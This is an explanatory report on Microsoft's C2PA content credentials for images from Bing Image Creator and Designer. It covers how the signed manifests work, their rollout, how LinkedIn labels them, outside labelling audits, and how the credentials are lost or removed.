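# Microsoft's content credentials on images from Bing Image Creator and Designer

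## What a content credential is and how it works on an AI-generated image

A content credential is a signed record of where an image came from, what made it and any later changes to it. In May 2023 Microsoft said it would attach content credentials to images from two of its AI products, Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer. Bing Image Creator is a web tool that turns a typed description into a picture. OnMSFT's *Build 2023* (2023) describes Designer as an AI program for making social media posts, greeting cards, branding and similar graphics.

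The credentials that Microsoft's servers write follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), so other companies' software can read them. According to AgentWiki, the coalition's founders in February 2021 were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) puts the membership at more than 500.

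### A seal for news, then a mark for synthetic pictures

Microsoft's part in the standard began with journalism. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft staff, recounts how a Microsoft Research team under Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, built a prototype for certifying news reports, videos and transcripts, so that readers could confirm that nobody had altered them on the way from the publisher. Project Origin, an alliance of Microsoft with the BBC and other news organisations, had the same aim. Adobe had meanwhile started the Content Authenticity Initiative to develop a similar record for photographs and design work. In 2021 the two groups agreed on one standard, and the press standards body IPTC (2023) describes C2PA as their joint project.

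Marking AI-generated images came later. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* reports that some people who have implemented or assessed the standard think its goals have shifted over time to cover more and more problems. The developers were thinking about AI from early on, though. *Together*, an essay on Horvitz's website, compares provenance to a wax seal on an envelope and explicitly says it was developed because of the rise of AI-generated content.

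But Horvitz's team designed the seal for genuine reports, whose publishers want to keep it on. The technique is weaker on an image from Bing Image Creator than on a BBC video, because someone who wants to pass the image off as a photograph has a reason to remove the seal.

### How the generator makes a credential

The credential is stored in a block of data called the manifest, which is normally inside the image file. The generator's software builds the manifest in stages, starting with statements about the image. For an image made entirely by a model, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) asks developers to include at least three statements: when the software created the image, which tool created it, and the digital source type. Its example is an image from a fictional program, Fabrikam Text2Image 3.5, created at 14:30 UTC on 15 March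 2026, with the source type "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".

The digital source type is a value from a fixed vocabulary that IPTC maintains. It is the main signal that lets another program recognise an AI image without interpreting free text. "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means a trained model made the whole image, with no existing picture as its main input. A photograph retouched with generative AI gets "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia" instead. Developers can optionally add the model's name, the prompt and any reference images.

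Microsoft's *Content credentials* describes the manifests for images made with Azure OpenAI, its service for developers. Each manifest contains a description, which is always "AI Generated Image"; the name of the tool, such as "Azure OpenAI DALL-E"; and a timestamp. Bing Image Creator and Designer are separate products, so their wording may differ.

Next the software binds the statements to the image with a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short string of bits (256 with the common algorithm SHA-256) that a program computes from the bytes of a file. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file. C2PA requires exactly one such binding in every standard manifest.

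The manifest is stored in the file it describes. In a JPEG it has to come before the image data, but its exact size is unknown until the signature exists. The software therefore reserves a gap in the file, leaves the gap out of the hash, and fills it with the manifest at the end.

The software then lists the location and hash of every statement, including the one that contains the image's hash. The standard calls this list a "claim". The software signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the private one. This single signature lets anyone detect changes to the image, the statements or the list. If the image changes, it no longer matches the hash in its statement. If a statement changes, it no longer matches its hash in the list, and if the list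 changes, the signature is no longer valid.

A public key is only a number, so the manifest also contains a certificate, an electronic document that ties the key to a named holder. The certificate uses X.509, the format also used for secure websites and signed PDFs. For an Azure OpenAI image, the public checking page at contentcredentials.org shows Microsoft Corporation as the credential's issuer. The software should also fetch a time-stamp from an outside authority at this point. Without one, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

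### How a program checks it

To check a credential, a program recomputes the hash from the image and compares it with the one in the manifest. It then verifies the signature with the public key and looks up the certificate on a trust list.

The trust list matters because anyone can generate a pair of keys and issue themselves a certificate in any name, and a signature made that way will still pass the mathematical check. The program therefore traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it and checks whether that authority is on the list. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if it is intact and its signature holds up, and "trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the list.

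C2PA's official list of certificate authorities came after Microsoft's announcement. C2PA (2025) dates the list to the January 2024 version of the specification and explains that authorities now join through a conformance programme with published requirements. Before that programme, C2PA kept an unofficial list internally.

The program also has to consider whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the key. The program can find out through an online query, but C2PA leaves the query optional because it can reveal to an outsider which image someone is checking.

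### One picture in three states

Suppose someone asks Bing Image Creator for a lighthouse in a storm and saves the file with its credential.

If the file has not changed, the check passes. The recomputed hash matches the recorded one, the signature is valid, and the certificate traces back to an authority on the trust list. The program can then show that Microsoft signed a statement that an AI tool made the image at a given time.

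If someone changes one pixel to the next shade of grey and leaves the manifest in place, no viewer would notice. The signature still verifies because the manifest is unchanged, but the hash of the altered image is entirely different from the recorded one, so the check fails. C2PA cautions that a mismatch does not show the cause, since somebody may have altered the image or the program may have picked up a manifest that belongs to another file. A mismatch also does not show how large the change was, because a one-pixel edit, JPEG recompression and a completely different picture all give the same result.

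When someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a second manifest with the hash of the altered picture and keeps the original manifest as history. It has to check the original manifest during the edit and record the result because, as C2PA explains, the old pixels are usually gone afterwards and nobody can test the old hash again. In C2PA's example of a person retouching an AI image, the new manifest has the source type "humanEdits" and only the older one shows the AI origin. A program that displays credentials would therefore miss the AI origin if it read only the latest source type.

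In the third state, the lighthouse image has all its original pixels but no manifest. A website may have discarded the manifest on upload, or somebody may have deleted it. The check doesn't fail, because there is no hash to compare, no signature to verify and no signer to look up.

A checker returns the same result for this file as for an ordinary phone snapshot without credentials, even though the image is still synthetic. **A missing credential is therefore no evidence that an image is a photograph.** Attaching credentials is voluntary under the standard, so an image may also come from a generator that never wrote any. Young and colleagues expect most files to yield no provenance until the standard is more widespread. World Privacy Forum points out that the technology recognises information somebody added on purpose and does not detect the traces that a model leaves in an image.

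People can just as easily make the opposite mistake and distrust media because it has no credential. C2PA answers "Maybe" to whether they should distrust such media, but asks them to assume nothing either way from the absence alone. People may find that hard to keep up. Young and colleagues think that once credentials are common, audiences could grow sceptical of anything without one. This would lead them to doubt genuine footage from people who lack the tools to add credentials, such as witnesses to human rights abuses.

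### Manifest, watermark and fingerprint

Press coverage has tended to conflate the manifest with a watermark. MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Integrates Content Credentials For AI-Generated Images* describes an "invisible digital watermark" in Bing that follows the C2PA standard and confirms the date of creation, and OnMSFT wrote of cryptographic methods that "watermark" images with metadata. Both reports describe functions of a signed manifest, which accompanies the pixels without changing them.

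An imperceptible watermark is embedded in an image's pixels. An encoder shifts their values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching decoder can read. The pattern usually carries a little information about provenance, or just an identification number with which to look it up. Young and colleagues distinguish fragile watermarks, which break under mild changes, from robust ones, which engineers design to survive certain edits and attacks. A robust watermark can still link the lighthouse image to its generator after the manifest is gone. It cannot show that the image is unchanged, because the watermark can remain after an edit.

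A fingerprint, or soft hash, is a compact code that software computes from how a picture looks, often using a much reduced version, without adding anything to the image. The software then compares the code with a database of codes for known images. Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one pixel changes, a fingerprint should stay the same after minor edits. It can therefore serve as a last resort when the manifest and watermark are both missing, provided that someone has already entered the image in the database. But two different pictures can produce the same code, so a match suggests an image's identity without proving it. C2PA and Young and colleagues both recommend that a person review the matches. Young and colleagues add that keeping the material for these reviews can make storage much more expensive.

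The standard lets developers combine the three. If the generator's operator keeps a copy of each manifest in an online repository, a watermark or fingerprint can be used to look up a lost one. But if a website has recompressed the lighthouse image, the image's hash still won't match the one in the recovered manifest, which describes the original file. Young and colleagues would show such a result only to forensic investigators, because the general public might trust it too much.

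### What a valid signature proves

A successful check establishes whose key was used to sign the manifest and that the content has not changed since, but not that the manifest's statements are true. C2PA states explicitly that credentials involve no judgement about truth. The check would still succeed if the signer had written that a camera took the lighthouse picture.

Believing the statements requires trusting the signer. This is fairly easy for an image from a company's own online generator, since the company that ran the model also wrote the statement and knows how the image was made. Young and colleagues even say that the statements are accurate when Microsoft both generates and signs an image online. They work for Microsoft, but their technical argument is reasonable. The keys stay in a guarded data centre, whereas keys on a camera or laptop are in a device whose owner may be the attacker.

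Under C2PA, even a trustworthy signer vouches only for the statements it made. The manifest can also contain text that a user typed in, which the signature covers but the signer does not vouch for. The certificate names the company, not the person who wrote the prompt. C2PA leaves personal identity out of the core standard to protect users' privacy, although extensions exist for people who want their name attached.

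## How Microsoft added credentials to Bing Image Creator and Designer

### The promise of May 2023

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the credentials on 23 May 2023 at Build, the company's developer conference. Bing Image Creator had launched only that March and Designer had opened to the public in April, but people had already made more than 200 million images with the Bing tool, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator will soon tag images and videos* (2023).

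Microsoft said it would "mark and sign" AI-generated content with metadata about its origin, following the C2PA standard. It promised support for "major image and video formats" in the coming months. Neowin noted that Microsoft didn't list the formats or give a firm date. When Microsoft reported on the two tools over the following year, it mentioned only images.

Google and Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, had announced their own labels shortly before. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Build 2023 Puts AI in Everything* (2023) presented Microsoft as following Google's lead, but IPTC thought Microsoft had gone a step further. All three companies planned to use IPTC's digital source type to mark an image as AI-made. Google and Midjourney would write it as ordinary metadata, which anyone with a metadata editor can change. A person could relabel an AI image as a photograph, or label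 a real photograph as AI-made to discredit it, and the file would show no trace of the change. Microsoft would sign the metadata, which would expose such changes, although people could delete signed metadata as easily as unsigned metadata.

Three weeks after Build, OnMSFT's *Microsoft starts watermarking Bing Image Creator generated images* (2023) described a small Bing icon at the bottom of a new image, which the reporter mistook for the promised metadata. The icon was part of the picture, so anyone could crop it off. The reporter saw no such icon on images from Designer.

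In July 2023 Microsoft and other leading AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), Microsoft describes the credentials as progress on one of these, a commitment to help the public identify AI-generated audio and visual content.

### Bing first, then Designer

On 21 September 2023 Microsoft announced that credentials for all AI-generated images and DALL-E 3, a new image model from OpenAI, would "begin to roll out soon" in Bing. Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* from the following week list credentials as shipped and state that all images from Bing Image Creator now have them. Microsoft had therefore kept its promise for one of the two tools after about four months.

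Designer got credentials later than Bing Image Creator, probably in the last three months of 2023. MediaPost still described them as planned after DALL-E 3 had reached Bing, which dates that article to about October. Microsoft reports that by the end of the year it was automatically attaching credentials to images from Designer, Microsoft Paint, and DALL-E 3 in Azure OpenAI.

Microsoft also shows what a Designer user would see, using an image made from the prompt "people using an AI system for farming in a corn field". Designer displayed the credential in a panel to the right of the picture, with the date and time of creation. Anyone who uploaded the file to a public checking site could see that a Microsoft product had made it, and when. The demonstration is good evidence that the feature existed, but it comes from the company itself and covers only one image, so it is weak evidence that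 every file had a credential.

Microsoft's list of products for the end of 2023 leaves out Bing Image Creator. *Together*, the February 2024 essay on Horvitz's website, also leaves it out, naming only Designer and "Designer in Copilot" (Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant). Microsoft probably hadn't withdrawn the feature from Bing, because it named Bing Image Creator again a few months later in a letter to a US senator.

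### The "invisible, digital watermark"

In May 2023 Microsoft accurately described the credentials as signed metadata. By September it had adopted the press's word, "watermark", announcing that credentials would "add an invisible digital watermark" to Bing's images. Microsoft repeated the phrase in the release notes and added that the watermark followed the C2PA specification.

Microsoft's description is misleading because a person who trusted it could check a screenshot of a Bing image, which has no manifest, and wrongly conclude that Bing had not made the image.

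The word "invisible" in the release notes may mean only that people cannot see metadata. Ho makes this point in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, an article Microsoft published in October 2024, and adds that people therefore need a tool to read it.

Reporters took the term "watermark" literally. PetaPixel's *Microsoft's New AI Hub 'Copilot' is Powered by Dall-E 3* (2023) compared the feature to Google's SynthID, which actually hides a signal in the pixels. MSPoweruser's *With content credentials feature on Bing, Microsoft will slap identifiers* (2023) said that software could detect the mark and that readers could use it to "track down the original creators". The second claim is wrong because the certificate names only Microsoft. MediaPost counted the watermark and the credentials as two separate safety features.

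Nothing in Microsoft's statements from 2023 indicates that the images also had a pixel watermark. According to the release notes, the "watermark" records the time of creation and confirms that the image is AI-generated, and the manifest does both. The company's 2024 transparency report is stronger evidence against a pixel watermark. In it, Microsoft describes attaching metadata to its images and discusses invisible watermarks as a different method that should be combined with credentials. If Bing Image Creator had already been using both, the report would have been the natural place to mention it.

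That isn't proof, because a company can add a watermark without advertising it. In August 2026 Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* reported a poorly documented pixel watermark in the Windows apps Paint and Photos, though the author is guessing that other Microsoft tools add it too.

### Credentials in an election year

Elections gave Microsoft a reason to promote the credentials in 2024. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Microsoft and 19 other companies, including OpenAI, announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. The signatories promised to develop provenance technology, detect and respond to election deepfakes, and make the public more aware of them.

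NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists who rate news sources, asked Designer for pictures that supported well-known false stories about politics, international affairs and elections. Microsoft reports that 12 percent of the 275 resulting images contained problematic content, and that the figure was 3.6 percent when it tried the same prompts again after improving its filters. Microsoft acknowledges that it cannot control images once they leave its platform. A credential is one of the few safeguards that can stay attached to the images its filters miss.

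Senator Mark Warner wrote to Microsoft about the accord and asked what it was doing to attach credentials to media made with its products. Microsoft (2024) replied in about May 2024, a year after Build, that it adds credentials to all images from its most popular consumer tools, "including Bing Image Creator, Microsoft Designer, Copilot", and that it also uses them in Azure OpenAI. It gave no figures or test results to show that all images from the consumer tools were covered.

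Warner had also asked whether Microsoft's licence terms require other companies to adopt such measures when they build its generators into their own products. Microsoft did not answer. The omission matters most for Azure OpenAI, because its images pass through customers' software before reaching the public, and the customers' developers decide what happens to the files there.

In October, Ho gave a slightly narrower description that covers Designer, Copilot, Paint and "select models" in Azure OpenAI, and again leaves out Bing Image Creator. Microsoft's *Report March 2025* (2025), filed under the EU's code of practice on disinformation, confirms that Bing still offered Image Creator at the end of 2024.

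To let voters read the credentials, Microsoft opened a public website, Content Integrity Check, where anyone can upload a file and see its provenance. It later offered a browser extension for the same purpose. In its feed, LinkedIn had meanwhile begun to label images and videos that carried credentials.

In March 2024 Microsoft also began a pilot that gave political campaigns and election organisations early access to Content Integrity Certify, a tool for adding credentials to their own authentic media. It extended the pilot to selected newsrooms in April. It also worked with Truepic on a phone app that signs photos, videos and audio as the user records them. Ho traces these tools to a prototype from Ukraine, where photographers were documenting the destruction of cultural sites after the 2022 invasion and wanted to show that their pictures were real.

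The pilot was closer to the standard's original purpose than the credentials on Bing's images were, because campaigns and newsrooms want viewers to find their signatures. But it was small, and Microsoft says in its 2025 filing that it designed the pilot mainly for the 2024 elections and to gather feedback. The company also believes that the Tech Accord helped limit the effect of deceptive AI content on that year's elections in the EU. Even if that is true, it is little evidence of what the credentials achieved, because the accord covered much more than provenance, including detection and training.

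### New models and less certain coverage

The 2023 and 2024 statements date from when Microsoft relied on OpenAI's DALL-E models. Microsoft has since built its own image generators, called MAI-Image. The first model appeared in autumn 2025 and the second in spring 2026, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) confirms that MAI-Image-2 is now part of Bing Image Creator. Microsoft has to connect its signing software to each generator it adds, so images from a new model do not automatically carry credentials.

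Microsoft's documents on the new models do not show whether it has done so. The *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), a technical summary from March, contains nothing on credentials or watermarks. The cards for two later versions, the *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) from June and the *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) from September, also contain nothing on either. These omissions are only weak evidence that Microsoft has not done so, because a model card describes a model and its training, and an application such as Bing Image Creator could sign the images afterwards.

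Microsoft offers both OpenAI's image models and its own MAI models through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft states in its documentation for the OpenAI models that all their images include credentials. Its mid-2026 guide to the MAI models explains how to request an image and save the resulting PNG file, but never mentions credentials. Instead, Microsoft asks developers to disclose themselves that the content is AI-generated. Developers would need to know about any credentials in order to preserve them, so the omission suggests that Foundry may not have been adding them to MAI images at that point. This doesn't show whether Bing Image Creator adds them, because Microsoft runs that application itself.

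The 2026 transparency report is vague on this point. Microsoft writes that it has advanced its "readiness to apply marking and attach provenance metadata" across "relevant product surfaces", and that its strategy pairs C2PA metadata with watermarking. Readiness to attach metadata is a weaker claim than Microsoft's statement to Warner that it was adding credentials to all images. A case study in the same report describes the safeguards for MAI-Image models in consumer applications. These include checks on prompts and finished images, and information for users about each model in Bing Image Creator, but not credentials or watermarks.

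Microsoft has a legal reason to mark these images. Office Watch reports that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required AI-generated content to carry a detectable, machine-readable mark. The requirement makes it more likely that Bing Image Creator marks its output in some form, at least in Europe, but it doesn't confirm that a particular file has a mark.

Ho clearly stated in an October 2024 article that Microsoft was attaching credentials to images from Designer, and Microsoft clearly stated the same about Bing Image Creator in its letter to Warner. Both statements predate the MAI-Image models, and both are the company's descriptions of its own products. The early press coverage does not independently confirm them. PetaPixel and MSPoweruser wrote on the day of the September 2023 announcement, before the release notes recorded the feature as shipped, and Office Watch's findings concern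 Paint and Photos.

An outside tester could easily check for credentials by making images with both tools, downloading the original files instead of taking screenshots, and opening them in Content Integrity Check or a similar reader. Bing Image Creator lets users choose between models, so the tester would have to repeat this for each one, because Microsoft might sign images from DALL-E but not those from MAI-Image-2.

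## How LinkedIn shows the credentials, and how often the labels appear

A manifest is invisible until software reads it. Microsoft's Content Integrity Check website and browser extension can read it, but they only help people who doubt a picture and choose to check it. A social network can check every upload and show the result to everyone who sees the post. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, began doing this in May 2024.

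### The "Cr" icon

LinkedIn checks the images and videos that members upload for C2PA data. If it finds any, it puts a small "Cr" icon in an upper corner. As Social Media Today reported at the launch, this happens automatically, so members don't have to declare anything.

Clicking the icon opens a summary of the credential. According to *Labeling AI-generated content is not as easy as it seems* (Kahn, 2024), the summary shows the camera model or AI program that produced the file, the person or organisation that signed the credential, the date and time of signing, and whether AI generated all or part of the content. *LinkedIn Content Credentials*, a guide from the data protection firm GDPR Local, lists one more field, "Created by", for the individual who made the work. For the lighthouse picture from Bing Image Creator, the summary should name Microsoft as the issuer and state that AI made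 the image. The "Created by" field would probably be empty.

GDPR Local warns that some credentials contain a camera's serial number or GPS location, which anyone who has the file can read because the manifest is signed but not encrypted.

**The icon means that a picture has credentials, whether or not AI made it.** Microsoft told Senator Warner that LinkedIn labels "human- or AI-generated content" if it has credentials. Digital Camera World's *New LinkedIn feature helps you prove authorship of your photographs* recommends the feature to photographers as a kind of signature. Viewers have to click the icon to see whether a picture is a photographer's own work or AI-generated.

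This follows the standard's design. C2PA's guidance for developers describes four levels of detail. The first shows only that C2PA data is present and whether it passes the cryptographic checks, and the second summarises the contents. LinkedIn's icon corresponds roughly to the first level and its panel to the second. But Social Media Today described the icon as a label for AI-generated content, so its readers could mistake a signed photograph for an AI-generated one.

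The icon also doesn't appear everywhere. Microsoft told Warner that LinkedIn would start with the feed and extend the labels to other parts of the site, including ads. GDPR Local describes the rollout as gradual, with some accounts and content not yet included. LinkedIn acknowledged at launch that it was "not yet possible to identify and label all AI-generated content", as quoted in MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content*.

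For pictures without a credential, LinkedIn relies partly on its members. Its rules forbid synthetic media that show a person saying or doing something they did not, unless the poster clearly discloses it. People who post deepfakes to deceive are unlikely to disclose them, but other members can report violations.

### What Microsoft told the Partnership on AI

Six months after the launch, Microsoft described LinkedIn's experience in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Partnership on AI (2024) released it on 19 November along with four others, all on "direct disclosure", meaning labels that tell an audience how AI made or changed something. The case study is based on LinkedIn's own answers to a long questionnaire. Much of what Kahn reports from it is a list of problems, which a company has little reason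 to exaggerate, so the self-reporting is less of a concern than it would normally be.

LinkedIn's first problem was that few creators attached credentials. Kahn notes that only a few cameras and phones added them by default at the time. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Adobe's AI tools added them automatically, although users could turn this off in some Adobe products. Credentials were largely optional for video.

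Kahn cited the example of Synthesia, a company that makes realistic AI avatars. It belongs to the Partnership and had run a trial of C2PA. Its head of corporate affairs, Alexandru Voica, often posted videos of his own avatar on LinkedIn, and none of them had the "Cr" label. Voica explained that credentials can make files much larger and so more expensive to process and store, that few customers had asked for them, and that many platforms' video software removed them anyway. He still expected that people would one day distrust anything without credentials by default.

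LinkedIn also reported that users were confused about what the "Cr" symbol meant. The panel's wording was another difficulty, because Microsoft's research had found that the choice between terms such as "certified", "verified" and "signed by" can significantly affect what people understand. "Verified" could suggest that someone has confirmed that the picture shows a real event, whereas "signed by" only names the signer. The panel that GDPR Local describes uses "Issued by", which is fairly neutral.

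Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*, a short summary of the case study, adds that engineers had to work out which technical details would help an audience most. Kahn gives no figures for how many people misread the icon or the wording. Microsoft's Project Provenance researches how people understand and use such signals, a question the company calls "underexplored".

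The case study included two security warnings:

- **False statements with a valid signature.** A creator can enter false metadata and then sign it properly. LinkedIn's panel would presumably show the false statement in the same format as a true one.
- **Doctored screenshots of the panel.** Someone can take a screenshot of the information LinkedIn displays, change the text in a photo editor and post the result on another network. The signature protects the original file but not a picture of LinkedIn's panel, so a viewer would have to find the original post and click the icon there.

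Claire Leibowicz, who led the Partnership's work on AI and media integrity, praised Microsoft and LinkedIn for answering candidly and sharing some of their internal debates. She also saw a reason creators might avoid credentials. In an earlier case study, Meta had found that users often shunned posts tagged "AI-generated", even when someone had only edited the content with AI or it was a cartoon. If LinkedIn's members react the same way, creators who keep the credential lose some of their audience.

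Leibowicz compared the labels to nutrition labels on food, and thought it was debatable which facts an average user should see. She wanted wider adoption, more agreement within the industry and eventually some government action. The Partnership's recommendations include standardising the information and the visual signals, and defining which uses of AI are significant enough to disclose. Horvitz was more optimistic in the same release, describing transparency about the origins of online content as "becoming a reality".

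### Two outside audits

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested in October 2025 whether the labels appear. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33 percent. Pinterest labelled the highest share of images, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled videos from its in-app generator but no other AI videos.

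Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. LinkedIn did not respond to several requests for comment. Leibowicz was sharper this time, asking companies to name the specific technical obstacles and not to use complexity as "a shield for inaction". Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, said that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. A missing label therefore doesn't always mean that the platform failed to find the credential.

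Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for first at 67 percent. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. IPTC used the results to work out which kinds of metadata the platforms were reading.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Metadata read, according to IPTC |
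|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA manifests from OpenAI and Google; not Meta's IPTC metadata |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA manifests and Meta's IPTC metadata; not Google's manifests |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's C2PA manifests; not Meta's IPTC metadata |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's IPTC metadata |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Apparently IPTC metadata only |

LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. All three companies use the digital source type to declare that AI made an image, but OpenAI and Google put it in a signed C2PA manifest, which LinkedIn reads, while Meta puts it in ordinary IPTC photo metadata, which LinkedIn ignores. If Indicator used roughly equal amounts of material from the three companies, missing all of Meta's would produce almost exactly the 67 percent that Indicator measured.

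Meta and LinkedIn both contributed to the result. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet Indicator found that it did not seem to be adding content credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site. LinkedIn could have read the simpler metadata, as Pinterest did. It may have ignored that metadata because unsigned metadata is easy to change, but its reason is unknown. IPTC recommends that AI companies include both kinds, which would give their disclosures the best chance of appearing on every platform.

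Pinterest got the same score but had a different problem. It read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, which use a different version of the C2PA specification and contain more complex statements. A platform can therefore recognise one generator's images and miss another's, even when both generators follow the standard. LinkedIn handled both versions, which is encouraging for Microsoft's images but doesn't guarantee that it would recognise them.

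Indicator also found that the device used for an upload affected whether a label appeared. This probably mattered less on LinkedIn than on other platforms, since LinkedIn labeled all of the Google and OpenAI content, according to IPTC.

Some of LinkedIn's improvement since October may be due to Google, which was applying C2PA metadata more consistently by March, according to Indicator. The two audits may also have used different mixes of tools, so the rise does not reliably measure changes at LinkedIn.

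David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that the March results show that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". That is too harsh on LinkedIn's software, which labelled everything that had a C2PA manifest from OpenAI or Google. But about a third of the test content still appeared on LinkedIn without a label, so the criticism is fairer when applied to the whole system.

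### What the audits leave untested

The March audit did not include a Microsoft generator. It measures how well LinkedIn reads other companies' credentials and provides no evidence that Bing Image Creator or Designer attaches them. Indicator's introduction to the October audit mentions tools from Google, Meta and TikTok but none from Microsoft, so it provides no such evidence either.

A tester could first confirm that files from the two tools have credentials, then post them on LinkedIn. Without the first step, a missing label could mean either that Microsoft never signed the image or that LinkedIn failed to show the credential.

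The 67 percent figure also doesn't apply to AI content on LinkedIn in general. Indicator chose tools from three large companies, at least two of which attach credentials. Members also post images from generators that attach none, and LinkedIn's credential check cannot identify those. Because Indicator posted only AI-generated content, its test didn't measure how often LinkedIn wrongly describes a photograph as AI-made.

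The audits also measure whether a label appeared, not whether anyone understood it. On LinkedIn the visible label is normally the "Cr" icon, and members who never click it may not learn that AI was involved.

LinkedIn could answer some of these questions with its own data. LinkedIn's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), a report to the EU covering January to June 2025, describes the icon and the panel in its answer on AI transparency, but that answer doesn't give the number of labelled images or videos, or the number of clicks. The report does give figures on other subjects, such as the 12,100 pieces of misinformation LinkedIn removed on its own initiative in the second half of 2024 and the two ads it restricted in the EU for misinformation in the first half of 2025. The part on AI transparency contains only written descriptions, with no table of results, so the EU's reporting format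 may not require a count.

### "Made with AI" on Microsoft's ads

In November 2026, a different label appeared on some ads in Bing search and elsewhere in Microsoft's advertising network. *Bing & Microsoft Ads With Made With AI Label* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the words "Made with AI" in a corner of the ad's image. This wording is much clearer than "Cr" because viewers don't have to click to learn that AI was involved.

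But the label depends on the advertiser, not on a credential. Advertisers declare, one at a time or in bulk, whether their images and videos include AI-generated content, and can then choose a visible mark where the ad format supports one. Microsoft also shows them "AI detection signals" for some files, but only for reference, and the advertiser remains responsible for the declaration. Schwartz doesn't mention content credentials. The detection signals might include them, but the label would still depend on what the advertiser declares and chooses.

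Microsoft had tightened its advertising rules two months earlier. *Microsoft Advertising sets rules for AI-generated ads* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that advertisers must disclose synthetic content and preserve provenance data. An ad made with Designer should therefore keep any credential it has. If the advertiser doesn't declare the synthetic content, though, the ad could apparently run without the "Made with AI" label even with the credential still in the file.

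## How credentials are lost or forged, and what Microsoft has done about it

LinkedIn can label an image only if the file still contains the manifest when a member uploads it, and ordinary handling often removes the manifest. A screenshot copies only the displayed pixels into a new file, so the manifest is lost. A program that converts an image to another format also writes a new file, which lacks the manifest unless the program supports C2PA. Social networks do much the same when they re-encode uploads into smaller copies. All three processes also change the image's bytes, so the old manifest would fail the hash check even if someone copied it into the new file.

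People also delete manifests on purpose, for example to pass off a synthetic picture as a photograph. Young and colleagues think an ordinary user can do this easily. A missing manifest doesn't show whether someone acted dishonestly, because accidental and deliberate removal can leave identical files.

Better software can prevent accidental loss of the manifest, but none of the measures described here stops someone from removing it deliberately. In *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, the software developer Xusheng Li (2026) found that Paint saves AI-generated images only in formats that keep the manifest (PNG, JPEG, GIF and Paint's own format). Young and colleagues want social networks to let users download complete manifests, and they describe a California law that will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible from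 January 2027.

As a demonstration, Young and colleagues made an image with credentials in Designer on 17 February 2026 and posted it on five platforms. LinkedIn showed the "Cr" icon automatically, but on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube the poster had to opt in to an AI label. This is direct evidence, though from Microsoft itself, that Designer was attaching credentials in 2026 and that LinkedIn could read them, which the Indicator audits did not test. But it is only one image, and a caption credits Adobe Firefly, so Designer may not have generated all of it. The demonstration also doesn't show whether the other four platforms removed the manifest or ignored it.

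### Sixty combinations and two reliable routes

Microsoft carried out the study in 2025 and published it in February 2026, to find out how reliable manifests, imperceptible watermarks and fingerprints are. Manifests are easy to remove, and fingerprints can match the wrong picture. Watermarks survive more handling, but a detector can miss a mark or report one that isn't there. Someone who works out the algorithm can also forge the mark. Young and colleagues conclude that no method is foolproof.

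The team then worked out what a checker could conclude if a generator used a signed manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint together. They assumed that the generator creates and signs the image in a secure data centre, and that databases link each watermark and fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest. The manifest in a file can match the image, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible results, including errors such as a database that does not respond. The team listed 60 combinations of these results.

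In 20 of them, a checker can be highly confident that the file is an exact copy of what the signer produced and that nobody has changed the statements about its origin. There are two ways to get there:

- **A validated manifest.** The manifest is in the file, its signature is valid and trusted, and its hash matches the image. This accounts for 16 of the 20 combinations, and the checker doesn't need to look at the watermark or fingerprint.
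- **A watermark that leads to a stored manifest.** The checker reads the watermark, finds the manifest in the online store and confirms that its hash matches the file. This accounts for the other four, in which the file's own manifest is missing or does not match, for instance because someone replaced it.

Another 28 combinations give low or very low confidence, and the remaining 12 give no information about provenance. A fingerprint match alone never gives high confidence.

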